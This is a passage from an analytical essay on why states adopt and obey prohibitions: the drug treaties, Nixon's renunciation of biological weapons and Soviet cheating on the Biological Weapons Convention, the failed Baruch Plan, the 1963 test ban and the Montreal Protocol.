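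The United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (1964) lists 73 states at the conference that adopted the treaty, including Afghanistan, Burma, Iran, Peru and Turkey, which all grew drug crops. Their delegates could accept the general description of a danger to mankind without believing that their own countries faced much of it.

### Near-universal adherence and poor results

Almost every country is formally a party to the 1961 Convention. Sweenie (2014), in *The Relationship between Norms and Hegemony*, counted 184 parties, and Levine found in 2002 that every country had some form of drug prohibition. Uruguay and Canada have since legalised the sale of cannabis to adults, but both remain parties to the treaty.

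Most governments also do much of what the treaties require. According to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *World Drug Report 2026*, courts around the world convicted about 2.2 million people of drug offences in 2024. Police and prosecutors dealt with some 5.9 million suspects, about two-thirds of them for using or possessing drugs.

This enforcement hasn't achieved the ban's purpose. An estimated 331 million people used drugs in 2024, or 6.2 percent of those aged 15 to 64, up from 5.2 percent a decade earlier, as UN News reported in *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026). Farmers grew coca on a record 385,100 hectares in 2024, almost three times the area of 2014, according to UNODC's *Trends in coca cultivation and cocaine manufacture*. Cocaine output more than quadrupled over the same decade, to 4,100 tonnes.

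Opium is the exception. According to UNODC's *List of findings*, illicit production fell by more than 70 percent from 2022 to 2025, to 2,100 tonnes, mainly because of a ban in Afghanistan. But the share of people using opiates hardly changed, going from 0.61 percent in 2020 to 0.57 percent in 2024. Traffickers also appear to be turning to synthetic opioids, some stronger than fentanyl.

Defenders of prohibition point to a longer period. World opium output fell by three-quarters over the twentieth century, according to MacArthur-Seal (2021), and India, China, Iran and Turkey all withdrew from the non-medical market. The rise in drug use since 2014 shows that prohibition has failed to eliminate it. But nobody knows how many people would use drugs today without the treaties, so the rise can't show that prohibition has had no effect.

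### Why producers enforced the rules weakly

A country with few addicts and no moral objection to opium had little reason to stop its farmers from selling the drug abroad, because it kept the income while the harm fell on foreigners. In 1905 and 1906, opium provided 16 percent of tax revenue in French Indochina, 20 percent in Siam and 53 percent in British Malaya. Governments with such interests helped write the early treaties. The Hague Convention set no limit on raw opium production, and a 1931 treaty restricting drug manufacture absolved states of responsibility for their colonies.

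Industrial producers behaved similarly. Germany, which had a large pharmaceutical industry, insisted that the Hague Convention should take effect only when every state had signed. The convention might never have taken effect if Britain had not written ratification into the Treaty of Versailles in 1919. In the late 1920s, about 16 tonnes of morphine and heroin a year leaked from legal factories into the illicit trade. The League of Nations had some success by publicly naming the companies responsible, because heroin was becoming disreputable and established firms had reputations to protect. The business then passed to criminals, who had no such concern.

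In Iran, enforcement of opium prohibition could depend closely on government income. The government prohibited poppy growing in 1946 under domestic and foreign pressure. After Iran nationalised its oil industry in the early 1950s and Britain blocked its oil exports, legal opium returned and supplied 20 percent of government revenue. Iran banned opium again in 1955, but by 1968 the illegal market had grown so large that the government allowed legal production again. Iran had many addicts of its own, so it had some reason to fear the drug, but not enough to keep the ban when money was short. Turkey, which had less to fear, resisted international controls for decades, banned the poppy in 1971 under American pressure, and permitted it again under state control three years later.

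### Did motives matter less than demand and profit?

A rival view is that demand, rather than conscience or fear, determined how much people used drugs. Paoli and colleagues provide much of the evidence. In Java, about one person in twenty used opium in the 1880s but only one in 600 did by 1928, although the Dutch colonial government sold it throughout. Javanese people had come to think of opium as old-fashioned, and many took up tobacco instead. In China, penicillin later replaced opium as a treatment for many illnesses. Demand for heroin grew again from the late 1960s, first in the United States and then in Europe, even though the strictest drug treaty up to that time was already in force.

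Fashion explains the long trends well, but it doesn't exclude moral belief. Opium went out of fashion partly because educated people had begun to consider smoking it reprehensible and, in China, to associate it with foreign oppression. Moral disapproval may have been more effective at changing what people wanted than what governments did. Fashion also can't explain why Chinese farmers cut production by 89 percent in five years, which they did because soldiers forced them to.

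Profit is harder for a government to overcome, because a successful ban increases it. Afghanistan was a major producer whose government did profess a moral objection. The Taliban outlawed the poppy on religious grounds in April 2022 and enforced the ban harshly enough to reduce cultivation by 95 percent in 2023, according to the UN Information Service (2024). Scarcity then raised the price of opium from less than $100 a kilogram to $570 in 2025. In 2026 the planted area more than quadrupled to 43,000 hectares, still far below the 232,000 of 2022. *Afghanistan opium production jumps fivefold as farmers find ways round Taliban ban* (Global Issues, 2026) describes farmers hiding poppies in cereal fields or behind compound walls. Farmers interviewed for *Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise* (Bjelica, 2026) said they had debts, too little water and no other crop that paid. Two of the Afghans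 interviewed had gone to Pakistan and Iran to grow poppies.

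## Why did states ban biological weapons, and did they obey?

Unlike exported opium, biological weapons endanger the country that produces them, so they should be a good candidate for a self-protective ban. They are bacteria, viruses or fungi that an attacker spreads to sicken people, animals or crops. The term often also covers toxins, poisons that living things make.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade the use of germs in war but not their manufacture. The United States signed it without ratifying it, and after the Second World War the American army developed biological weapons at Fort Detrick in Maryland. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave them up. He limited American research to defence, asked for plans to dispose of the stocks, and endorsed the principles of a British draft treaty that led to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

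### The advice to Nixon

*The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) uses declassified papers to show that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected growing criticism of the country's chemical and biological programmes. In October the staff of the National Security Council summarised the results. They argued that lethal germs were useful mainly for killing whole populations, which American nuclear weapons would probably do anyway in an all-out war. Germs were also a poor means of retaliation, because the United States would need time to realise it had been attacked and more time to strike back, and the enemy's people would then take time to fall ill.

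The staff also considered germs unpredictable, since a small amount could infect hundreds of square miles and nobody could be sure that the infection would stay within the target. A secret attack on Americans was possible, but the government would probably never identify the attacker, so a stockpile would be no use against it. Only public health measures, and perhaps better warning devices, would help. Keeping lethal germs would also do political damage that the staff called unacceptable.

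*U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni 2014) reprints the minutes of the council's 18 November meeting. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued for keeping the weapons as a deterrent. He said that agents and delivery systems cost only $7 million a year, and that the plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production in 30 days but would take two or three years to reopen if it closed. Laird thought germs had no value as a deterrent. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, warned that nobody knew how the germs would spread or whether they would start an epidemic. Wheeler then conceded that the chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and that they wanted a small defensive research programme.

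A state may give up a weapon because it is useless or because it endangers the state itself. In the sum set out earlier, a useless weapon has a small *g*, the gain from breaking the ban, while a weapon that could cause an epidemic at home has a large *h*, the harm that the state does to itself. Most of the advice to Nixon concerned *g*. A ban that depends on a small *g* is fragile, because germs might become more useful and might already be useful to a state without nuclear weapons.

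Nixon put more weight on *h* in public. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), he warned that biological weapons might cause global epidemics and damage the health of future generations. He also assured Americans that the decision would not leave them vulnerable to an enemy who ignored "these rational restraints".

Nixon's advisers weighed the political damage that would have come from other governments and Americans who condemned the weapons. This was not a self-protective reason, because those critics objected largely on moral grounds.

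### Meselson's argument about cheap weapons

The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson visited Fort Detrick in 1963 as a consultant to the American arms control agency. In Statecraft's interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalls asking a colonel why the army made anthrax spores. The colonel said they would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs.

Meselson thought this was an excellent reason not to make them. The United States benefited from nuclear weapons being so expensive that few countries could afford them. If the army developed a cheap weapon that could kill as many people, poorer states could have one too, and the United States would have paid to destroy its own advantage. Germ weapons require far less money and skill than nuclear ones. In Meselson's view, the main obstacle is that a government first has to decide it wants them, and other governments might get the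 idea from an American programme.

This argument appeals only to American self-interest, and it would hold even if no germ ever escaped from an American laboratory. But it works only for a rich state. A poor state could accept all of Meselson's facts and conclude that it should start work on biological weapons at once. Meselson's argument therefore gave the United States a reason to want a worldwide ban, but many other countries no reason to join.

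Meselson also had unusual access to the White House. He and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had been friends at Harvard. After the 1968 election they met by chance at an airport. Kissinger asked what he should do about Meselson's subject, and Meselson offered to write him some papers. Wampler says these covered the weapons' high risk and limited usefulness, which were also the main themes of the official review.

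It is uncertain how much the argument about cheapness influenced Nixon. The council's staff noted that germs were inexpensive and that virtually any industrial nation could make them, but they did not list this among the reasons for giving them up, and Nixon did not mention it in his statement. Meselson gave the interview at 94, more than half a century after the events, and he had good reason to remember the argument he found unbeatable. Other scientists had been giving similar advice, including a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee, which had already recommended that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare and destroy its stocks.

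The evidence that Meselson influenced Nixon is better for the decision on toxins, which Nixon's statement had left unsettled. The army had 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin, but the Joint Chiefs thought that only an incapacitating toxin was worth further research. They still wanted to keep the option open by classifying toxins as chemical weapons. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Decisions 1969-1970* lists *What Policy for Toxins?* among the papers that Meselson wrote for Kissinger. In it he quoted a question from a newspaper editorial: how could the president renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism? In February 1970 Nixon renounced toxins, however they were made. Military arguments had left officials divided, but the argument about reputation succeeded. Kissinger later told Meselson that Nixon had cared only about the paper's section on the president's authority and credibility.

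### Protest, diplomacy and Nixon's feelings

Public anger put the subject on the agenda. In 1968 the army accidentally released nerve agent in Utah and thousands of sheep died. In July 1969 the press reported a chemical weapons leak at an American base on Okinawa. The Japanese government had not known the weapons were there. Critics of the Vietnam War also objected to the tear gas and herbicides American forces were using.

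Nearly all of these complaints were about chemicals. Nixon promised not to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals first, but he kept a stockpile for retaliation, and American forces went on using tear gas in Vietnam. The protests therefore explain why the government held a review much better than they explain its result. Laird worried that people who opposed germ warfare would also turn against chemical weapons, which he considered necessary. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* records that he told his staff to stop using the term "CBW" because it lumped the two programmes together. Giving up biological weapons may have helped him protect the chemical stockpile.

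Diplomatic pressure was mild. Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons in July 1969, and the American ambassador to the United Nations told the council that a generally cooperative position would avoid any immediate trouble there. The options paper for the meeting argued that supporting the British draft in principle would bring political benefits without limiting American options. Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, which turned Nixon's decisions into instructions, included both support for the draft and the decision to give up the weapons. But officials had concluded that the weapons had little military value before deciding what to do about the treaty.

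Nixon may have disliked the weapons personally. Kissinger gave him *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space, and told Meselson that it made a big impression. Nixon opened the November meeting by calling the subject unpleasant. But according to his speechwriter William Safire, he also said that the United States would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, which doesn't suggest that he was horrified by killing civilians. He also wanted credit for the decision. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, could not have achieved it. Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs.

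The president's different treatment of chemical and biological weapons is the best evidence that usefulness mattered most. He faced the same protesters and heard moral objections to both, but he gave up only biological weapons, which most of his advisers considered useless.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet Union at first insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but in 1971 it accepted a separate treaty on germs. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver these agents. The ban depends on purpose rather than a fixed list of diseases, so it also applies to organisms discovered or engineered since 1972.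 This rule also makes cheating hard to recognise, because vaccine laboratories need dangerous germs too.

The parties created no inspectorate. A government that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto a resolution. The options paper of November 1969 had warned that the British draft included no on-site verification, and that supporting it might weaken American objections to promises that could not be verified in other treaties.

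The United States could accept this weakness because it had already decided to give up its biological weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. American officials believed that an enemy's secret stockpile gave them no reason to rebuild their own, so they did not think they were in a trust game. On that assumption, inspection was desirable but hardly essential. They had much less reason to assume that Soviet officials thought the same way.

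### What the appeal to conscience added

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention say in its preamble that using germs as weapons would be "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". Nixon gave both a self-protective and a moral reason for the treaty when he sent it to the Senate in August 1972. He told senators that it would enhance American security and help to ensure that biology served mankind instead of destroying it (Byron 2012, *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy*).

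The moral wording gave poorer states a reason to join that did not depend on having nuclear weapons. Few governments would have signed a treaty whose stated purpose was to stop them from acquiring a cheap substitute for American bombs. The wording also gave governments a reason for restraint that would survive changes in technology. Scientists learned to transfer genes between organisms during the 1970s, and within a decade of the treaty's signing, people were discussing whether this would make germs more effective weapons. If the ban had rested only on the military judgement of 1969, it would have been open to reconsideration, whereas governments that found biological weapons repugnant would have rejected them however effective they became.

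Condemnation also makes exposure more damaging. Meselson repeats an argument from a former Soviet negotiator, who imagined a committee discussing whether to start a secret programme. The soldiers are in favour because there are no inspectors. Then someone from the foreign ministry asks what will happen to current negotiations if the other side finds out. Because of the treaty, that official has an objection to raise even without verification. We cannot know how much of this effect comes from the preamble and how much from the legal promise, since governments would also resent a broken promise that contained no moral language. Such an official can also easily lose the argument, as the Soviet Union's own secret programme shows.

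### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and was one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep its official documents. In 1973 it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to make medicines and vaccines for civilians. Biopreparat's scientists secretly developed anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases as weapons, and tried to make bacteria that would resist antibiotics. The Defence Ministry also ran its own laboratories. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, far more than the American one ever had.

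In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. Wampler calls it the deadliest accident in any biological warfare programme of the Cold War. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and repeated this when American diplomats questioned them in 1980. Meselson considered this explanation plausible for years. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military was responsible, and Meselson took a team to the city to investigate. They found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Sheep and cattle had died in villages further along the same line.

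The accident ought to have persuaded a selfish state to stop, because the weapon killed the people it was supposed to defend. The Soviet government responded by expanding anthrax production and moving it to a remote Biopreparat plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

### Why self-protection failed in Moscow

Anthrax doesn't normally pass from person to person, so the outbreak ended without threatening the rest of the country, let alone the leaders in Moscow. They could treat the 66 deaths as an industrial accident and reduce the danger by moving the work to a better site. Smallpox does spread between people, but Soviet officials had some reason to think they could contain it. In 1971 it infected ten people in the Kazakh town of Aralsk and killed three before quarantine and mass vaccination stopped it. A retired Soviet general later attributed the outbreak to a weapons test. Neither episode produced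 the uncontrollable epidemic that Nixon had described, so *h* remained small for a government that placed little value on a few dozen lives.

The Soviet Union expected to gain more from biological weapons than the United States did. According to a talking paper that Mauroni reprints in part, the CIA believed in 1969 that Soviet doctrine treated chemical and biological weapons as weapons of mass destruction, for use in retaliation during a general nuclear war. American officials considered biological weapons redundant in such a war, but Soviet officials evidently thought them worth having. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, said that the Soviet Union had planned to deliver plague, smallpox and anthrax to American cities by missile. Soviet biologists also had a reason to promise new weapons, because political interference under Stalin and his successor had badly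 damaged their field, and military money helped them build modern laboratories.

Soviet officials also suspected that the United States was cheating, and Wampler mentions several things that encouraged this suspicion. In 1964 a retired head of the American programme had said that spraying the Soviet Union with brucellosis bacteria could stop an invasion of Western Europe. The United States could also study how to attack as part of its defensive research. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept anthrax, smallpox and other germs in violation of Nixon's order. The quantities were small, including 100 grams of anthrax, but the discovery made American assurances look worthless.

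The Senate revelations could have helped keep the programme going, but they could not have started it, because they came two years after the Soviet Union created Biopreparat. Distrust mattered because Soviet leaders expected germ weapons to be useful. If they had agreed with Laird that such weapons deterred nobody, distrust would have been a weak reason to build them.

Finally, they ran little risk of discovery. In 1969 the council's staff had described the Soviet threat as "unclear, undefined and undetectable". A fermenter for vaccines looks much like one for anthrax, and the treaty gave no one the right to inspect either. Even after Sverdlovsk, foreign governments could not enter the plant without Soviet permission. Proof came mainly from defectors, beginning with the Biopreparat scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. With *g* high, *h* low and the probability of detection close to zero,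 a calculating state had good reason to break the ban.

### States that obeyed and states that did not

The Soviet case is the worst, but the rest of the record looks good. *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lele, 2025) counts 189 parties after Kiribati joined in May 2025. Most have never had a biological weapons programme, and no party defends a right to one. Lele calls Japan's attacks on China before and during the Second World War the only fully documented modern use of biological weapons by a state. This is true only of attacks on people, since he also describes German agents infecting horses, cattle and other animals bound for the Allies during the First World War.

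This record is weaker evidence for the treaty than it seems. States rarely used germs before 1972 either, and the reasons that persuaded Nixon's advisers would have discouraged them even without a treaty. Compliance by governments that never wanted the weapons is also little evidence that the ban can restrain those that do. Governments that did want them have a mixed record. South Africa, a party to the treaty from 1975, ran a secret programme in the 1980s that supplied poisons and germs to kill the government's opponents. Iraq signed in 1972 but did not ratify until 1991, and in between it filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin. It did not use them in the Gulf War, when it faced enemies with nuclear weapons.

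A state can also harm itself without a weapons programme. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI eventually concluded that the culprit was a scientist at the US army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick. He killed himself before any trial, and outside experts questioned parts of the scientific evidence.

In its 2025 compliance report, the American State Department concluded that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes, in violation of the convention. It expressed concern about work in China and Iran without reaching the same conclusion. These are intelligence judgements, and the government publishes little of the evidence behind them. American agencies were just as firm in 2002 that Iraq was making biological weapons, and they were wrong. Russia denies the accusation and accuses the United States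 of military research in Ukrainian laboratories. When Russia asked the Security Council to investigate in November 2022, only China voted with it. If another state brought a complaint against Russia to the Council, Russia would veto it.

From 1995 to 2001, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have let inspectors visit laboratories and factories. The United States rejected it in July 2001. Wampler writes that the Bush administration did so because it doubted that inspection would work and feared for defensive research and commercial secrets. Meselson, who had taken part in the talks, blames the drug industry's trade association for assuming that its members would object. When he later asked Roy Vagelos, the head of the drug company Merck, Vagelos told him that the association had never consulted him and that he would have welcomed inspection. Vagelos explained that the valuable secrets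 were in the research laboratories, not the factories. But Statecraft quotes Meselson as wary of a protocol that critics could easily dismiss as useless, because it might convince governments that cheating was easy.

The parties returned to the question in December 2022, when they set up a working group on verification, compliance and other measures. They hoped it would finish by the end of 2025. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the United Nations that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with a verification system based on AI. The working group missed its target date, and the treaty still had no inspectors at the start of 2026. The group must finish by the next review conference, which is due by 2027.

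## What happened when a danger threatened every state at once?

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention accepted each other's promises without inspection. In 1946 American officials refused to accept such promises about the atomic bomb, which many of them described as a danger to all humanity, and the negotiations failed. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and nearly all have kept to the agreement. Both the bomb and the loss of ozone threatened every country, including those creating the danger. Even a selfish state that accepted the facts would seem to have had reason to join both agreements, so something besides the danger must explain why only the one on ozone succeeded.

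### The Baruch Plan

In 1944, before anyone had built an atomic bomb, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt that the weapon would lead to an arms race unless countries put atomic energy under international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how international control became official American policy within two years. After atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, many people expected another major war to wipe out cities and kill millions.

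In March 1946 a State Department committee and its consultants, among them the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, produced the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They didn't think inspectors alone could stop a government with its own uranium mines and reactors from making bombs, so their plan proposed a United Nations agency that would own the world's supplies of uranium and thorium, run every dangerous plant, and provide countries with fuel for power stations. The agency would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would gain a decisive lead if the system broke down. The consultants also believed they could "denature" the fuel to make it useless for weapons, which turned out to be impossible.

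President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. Baruch changed it to leave more of the mining and refining to private companies, punish violators swiftly, and prevent any country from using its Security Council veto to escape punishment. In his speech of 14 June 1946, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, he described the choice as "World Peace or World Destruction" and warned that war would harm victors and neutrals as well as the defeated. But he did not expect fear to be enough, because terror, he said, had never stopped people from using a weapon. Under his proposal, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after a system of control was working.

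Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months. Each government would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. The American ambassador in Moscow cabled Washington that the Soviet press had reported that six governments, including Britain's and China's, approved of Baruch's proposals (Smith, 1946, *501.BC Atomic/6–2246*). At the end of December, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report that included the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so its abstention was enough to stop it.

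### Why neither side put joint restraint first

The order of the steps mattered because each plan required the other side to give up its advantage first. Baruch wanted an early survey of uranium deposits, which would have told the Americans about Soviet resources while the United States still had its bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the United States was asking to see the Soviet Union's only two cards, its secrecy about its research and about its uranium, before deciding whether to continue the game. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could be sure what Soviet laboratories were doing. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any order would have worked. Inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have revealed so much that Soviet leaders would have seen it as a threat to their country's survival.

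The evidence suggests that neither side ranked joint restraint first, as both would in a trust game. American forces were going home while a large Soviet army remained in Europe. OSTI's *International control*, an American government history, gives this as the reason the United States would not surrender its bombs without adequate controls. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually told officials that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build its own bomb, so those who believed him had little reason to fear a failed negotiation. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Historians largely conclude that Baruch's team preferred no agreement to one that required further concessions.

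Stalin was even less interested. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, discusses cables from November 1946 in which Stalin approved a Soviet proposal for inspection. A scientific adviser had recently complained that the Soviet delegation seemed to oppose verification altogether, so the proposal was probably meant to win an argument rather than reach an agreement. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

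In the earlier sum, *h*, the harm a state does to itself, was small. The danger came from other countries' atomic bombs, and building one didn't endanger the builder in the way that breeding a germ might. A government could believe that an atomic war would ruin everyone and still conclude that it was safer with the weapon than without it. Better inspection would have helped two governments that wanted a ban and distrusted each other, but these two had other priorities.

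A leader's horror of nuclear weapons was not enough to secure international control of them. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whose book is the subject of LSE's *The Most Awful Responsibility*, argues that Truman was perhaps the most anti-nuclear American president of the twentieth century. Yet Zaidi and Dafoe find that Truman lost interest in international control by mid-1946, after deciding that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy.

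### Fear for humanity and fear of the enemy

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, developed a general theory of why macrosecuritisation fails. His dissertation, which the tribute *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023* summarises, starts from the fact that there is no world government to act for humanity, so the outcome depends on the great powers. Their leaders hear competing arguments that the weapon threatens humanity, so countries must control it together, and that a rival threatens the nation, so the nation must be stronger. Macrosecuritisation fails when the second argument prevails and leaders fear the rival more than the common danger.

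Sears names three things that influence which account prevails: the stability of the balance of power, the power and interests of the domestic groups that promote each account, and leaders' own beliefs about threats. All three were unfavourable in 1946. The war had just destroyed the old balance of power. Groves controlled the secret information on which American estimates depended, and he won arguments by pointing out that his opponents hadn't seen it. Stalin doesn't seem to have feared either the bomb's destructive power or an arms race.

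It is less obvious why the two accounts should conflict. Humanity includes the nation, so a leader who wanted to protect only the nation would still have had a reason to prevent humanity's destruction. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, argues that protecting humanity will succeed only if states come to regard it as part of their national security. Lewis-Jones thinks nuclear powers resist this partly because the weapons have become part of how they see themselves. That may be true now, but it can't explain Stalin's attitude in 1946, when he had no bomb. Timing is a simpler explanation. Soviet troops were already in the middle of Europe, whereas a war in which both sides used atomic bombs was at least several years away. Leaders who took both dangers seriously could still deal with the nearer one first.

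### How the bomb became hard to give up

The political scientist Matthew Rendall builds on Sears's theory in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (*European Journal of International Relations*, 2026). He argues that when the bomb was new and comparatively easy to give up, leaders disagreed about how dangerous it was. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built armies and alliances around the weapon. This is an example of what scholars call the Collingridge dilemma, in which a society can most easily change a technology before it knows what harm the technology will do. There was little time to act, as the world had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959. Florian Rabitz (2025) proposes a similar sequence for new technologies in general. Uncertainty and differences in countries' capabilities prevent strong international rules at first,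 and dependence on the technology prevents them later.

Rendall's other explanation is that people readily postpone action against rare catastrophes. Many people credit nuclear weapons with making major wars less frequent, but a war that did occur would be far more destructive. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent every year. The chance is then about 4 percent over a four-year presidential term and about 63 percent over a century, so each president can reasonably expect to leave office before a nuclear war happens. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, calls deterrence a "front-loaded good" because people living now and in the near future get a disproportionate share of its benefits, while later generations bear much of the risk.

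Voters don't seem to make this calculation deliberately. In surveys, many Americans and Russians have said that nuclear war could well kill them, yet few have named it as one of their country's biggest problems. Research from the 1980s suggests that people considered it a worry for the distant future, unlike unemployment, and thought they could do nothing about it. Uchaev and Kvartalnov argue instead, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, that a world of sovereign states encourages leaders to treat nuclear weapons as something humanity can live with indefinitely. Leaders who do so no longer see the danger as fatal, so they aren't knowingly putting it off.

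Rendall believes that deterrence will eventually fail if states rely on it forever. That follows if the yearly risk of failure never falls below some fixed level, but not if governments keep reducing it quickly enough. Recent events give little reason to expect such reductions. The University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* describes reports that China is increasing its missile stockpiles, and notes that France announced an expansion of its arsenal in 2026. If Rendall is right about the incentives, whether a ban counts as self-protective depends partly on whether a state's "own people" include people not yet born. Successive governments that care only about their living citizens may each think deterrence is a good gamble.

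### The test ban of 1963

Fear had more effect once nuclear weapons began to harm the people they were supposed to protect. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific scattered radioactive ash over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Other tests spread strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in bones, around the world, and American children took it in through the milk they drank. Scientists and volunteers in St Louis collected children's baby teeth and found that the amount of strontium-90 in them was rising.

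The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating an end to all nuclear tests in 1958, but they could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The Americans feared that without inspections they might mistake a small underground explosion for an earthquake. In August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. They needed no inspectors for this ban, because each side could detect explosions in those three places from outside the other's territory.

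Fallout was only one of their reasons. The missile crisis had frightened leaders on both sides, and American officials hoped that a ban would hinder China's efforts to get the bomb. The treaty also required little sacrifice from the signatories. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, almost all of them underground, and went on improving their weapons. France and China, which still had arsenals to develop, refused to sign. China tested its first bomb in 1964. France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

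The treaty ended most of the fallout but did much less to control arms, because the public had mainly feared the tests rather than the bombs. Once testing moved underground, governments were under less pressure to go further.

### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer, in the upper atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts and damage crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, would destroy ozone. Manufacturers used these stable, inexpensive chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays in the late 1970s, but the European Community resisted deeper cuts. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring.

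Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Industrial countries agreed to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Scientists had not yet settled what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole, but measurements from aircraft soon confirmed that chlorine from CFCs was responsible. The treaty allowed the parties to tighten the limits as new evidence emerged. In 1990 they agreed to stop making CFCs altogether by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries up to 1996.

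The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion in 1985 dollars and bring it benefits of almost $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States made the same cuts alone, it would still gain almost $1.4 trillion, or about 65 times the cost, so it had no reason to wait for other countries. The economist Scott Barrett sets out these figures in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003).

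These totals include deaths as late as 2165 and depend on the value officials placed on saving a future life, so they aren't precise. But even if the estimated benefits were fifty times too high, acting alone would have been worthwhile. The larger gain from joint action also gave the United States a selfish reason to recruit other countries.

Other governments faced different costs and risks. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, in *The Interest-based Explanation of International Environmental Policy*, classify countries by their vulnerability to environmental damage and the cost of reducing it. They expect a vulnerable country with low costs to be a "pusher" that demands strict rules, and a country with high costs and little vulnerability to be a "dragger". "Intermediates" are vulnerable but have high costs, while "bystanders" have low costs and little vulnerability. Most governments' positions on ozone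 fit this scheme, but two important ones do not fit well. The scheme would class West Germany as a dragger and the United States as an intermediate, yet both supported large cuts by the end of the negotiations. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta present their explanation as partial. It can allow for some changes of position, because new technology may reduce a country's costs and make its government more willing to act.

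### Trade restrictions, payments and illegal production

The treaty used trade restrictions to encourage governments to join, rather than relying on them all having the same reason to do so. Its parties banned imports of CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later exports to them. They also restricted trade in products containing CFCs. As more large economies joined, a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and customers. This removed much of the advantage of free riding, and the threat of restrictions was usually enough to persuade countries to join.

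Poorer countries had done little to cause the problem, and some had ambitious plans to produce refrigerators. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to make their cuts, but China and India still refused to join. In 1990 industrial countries agreed to create a fund to pay the additional costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion for projects in developing countries.

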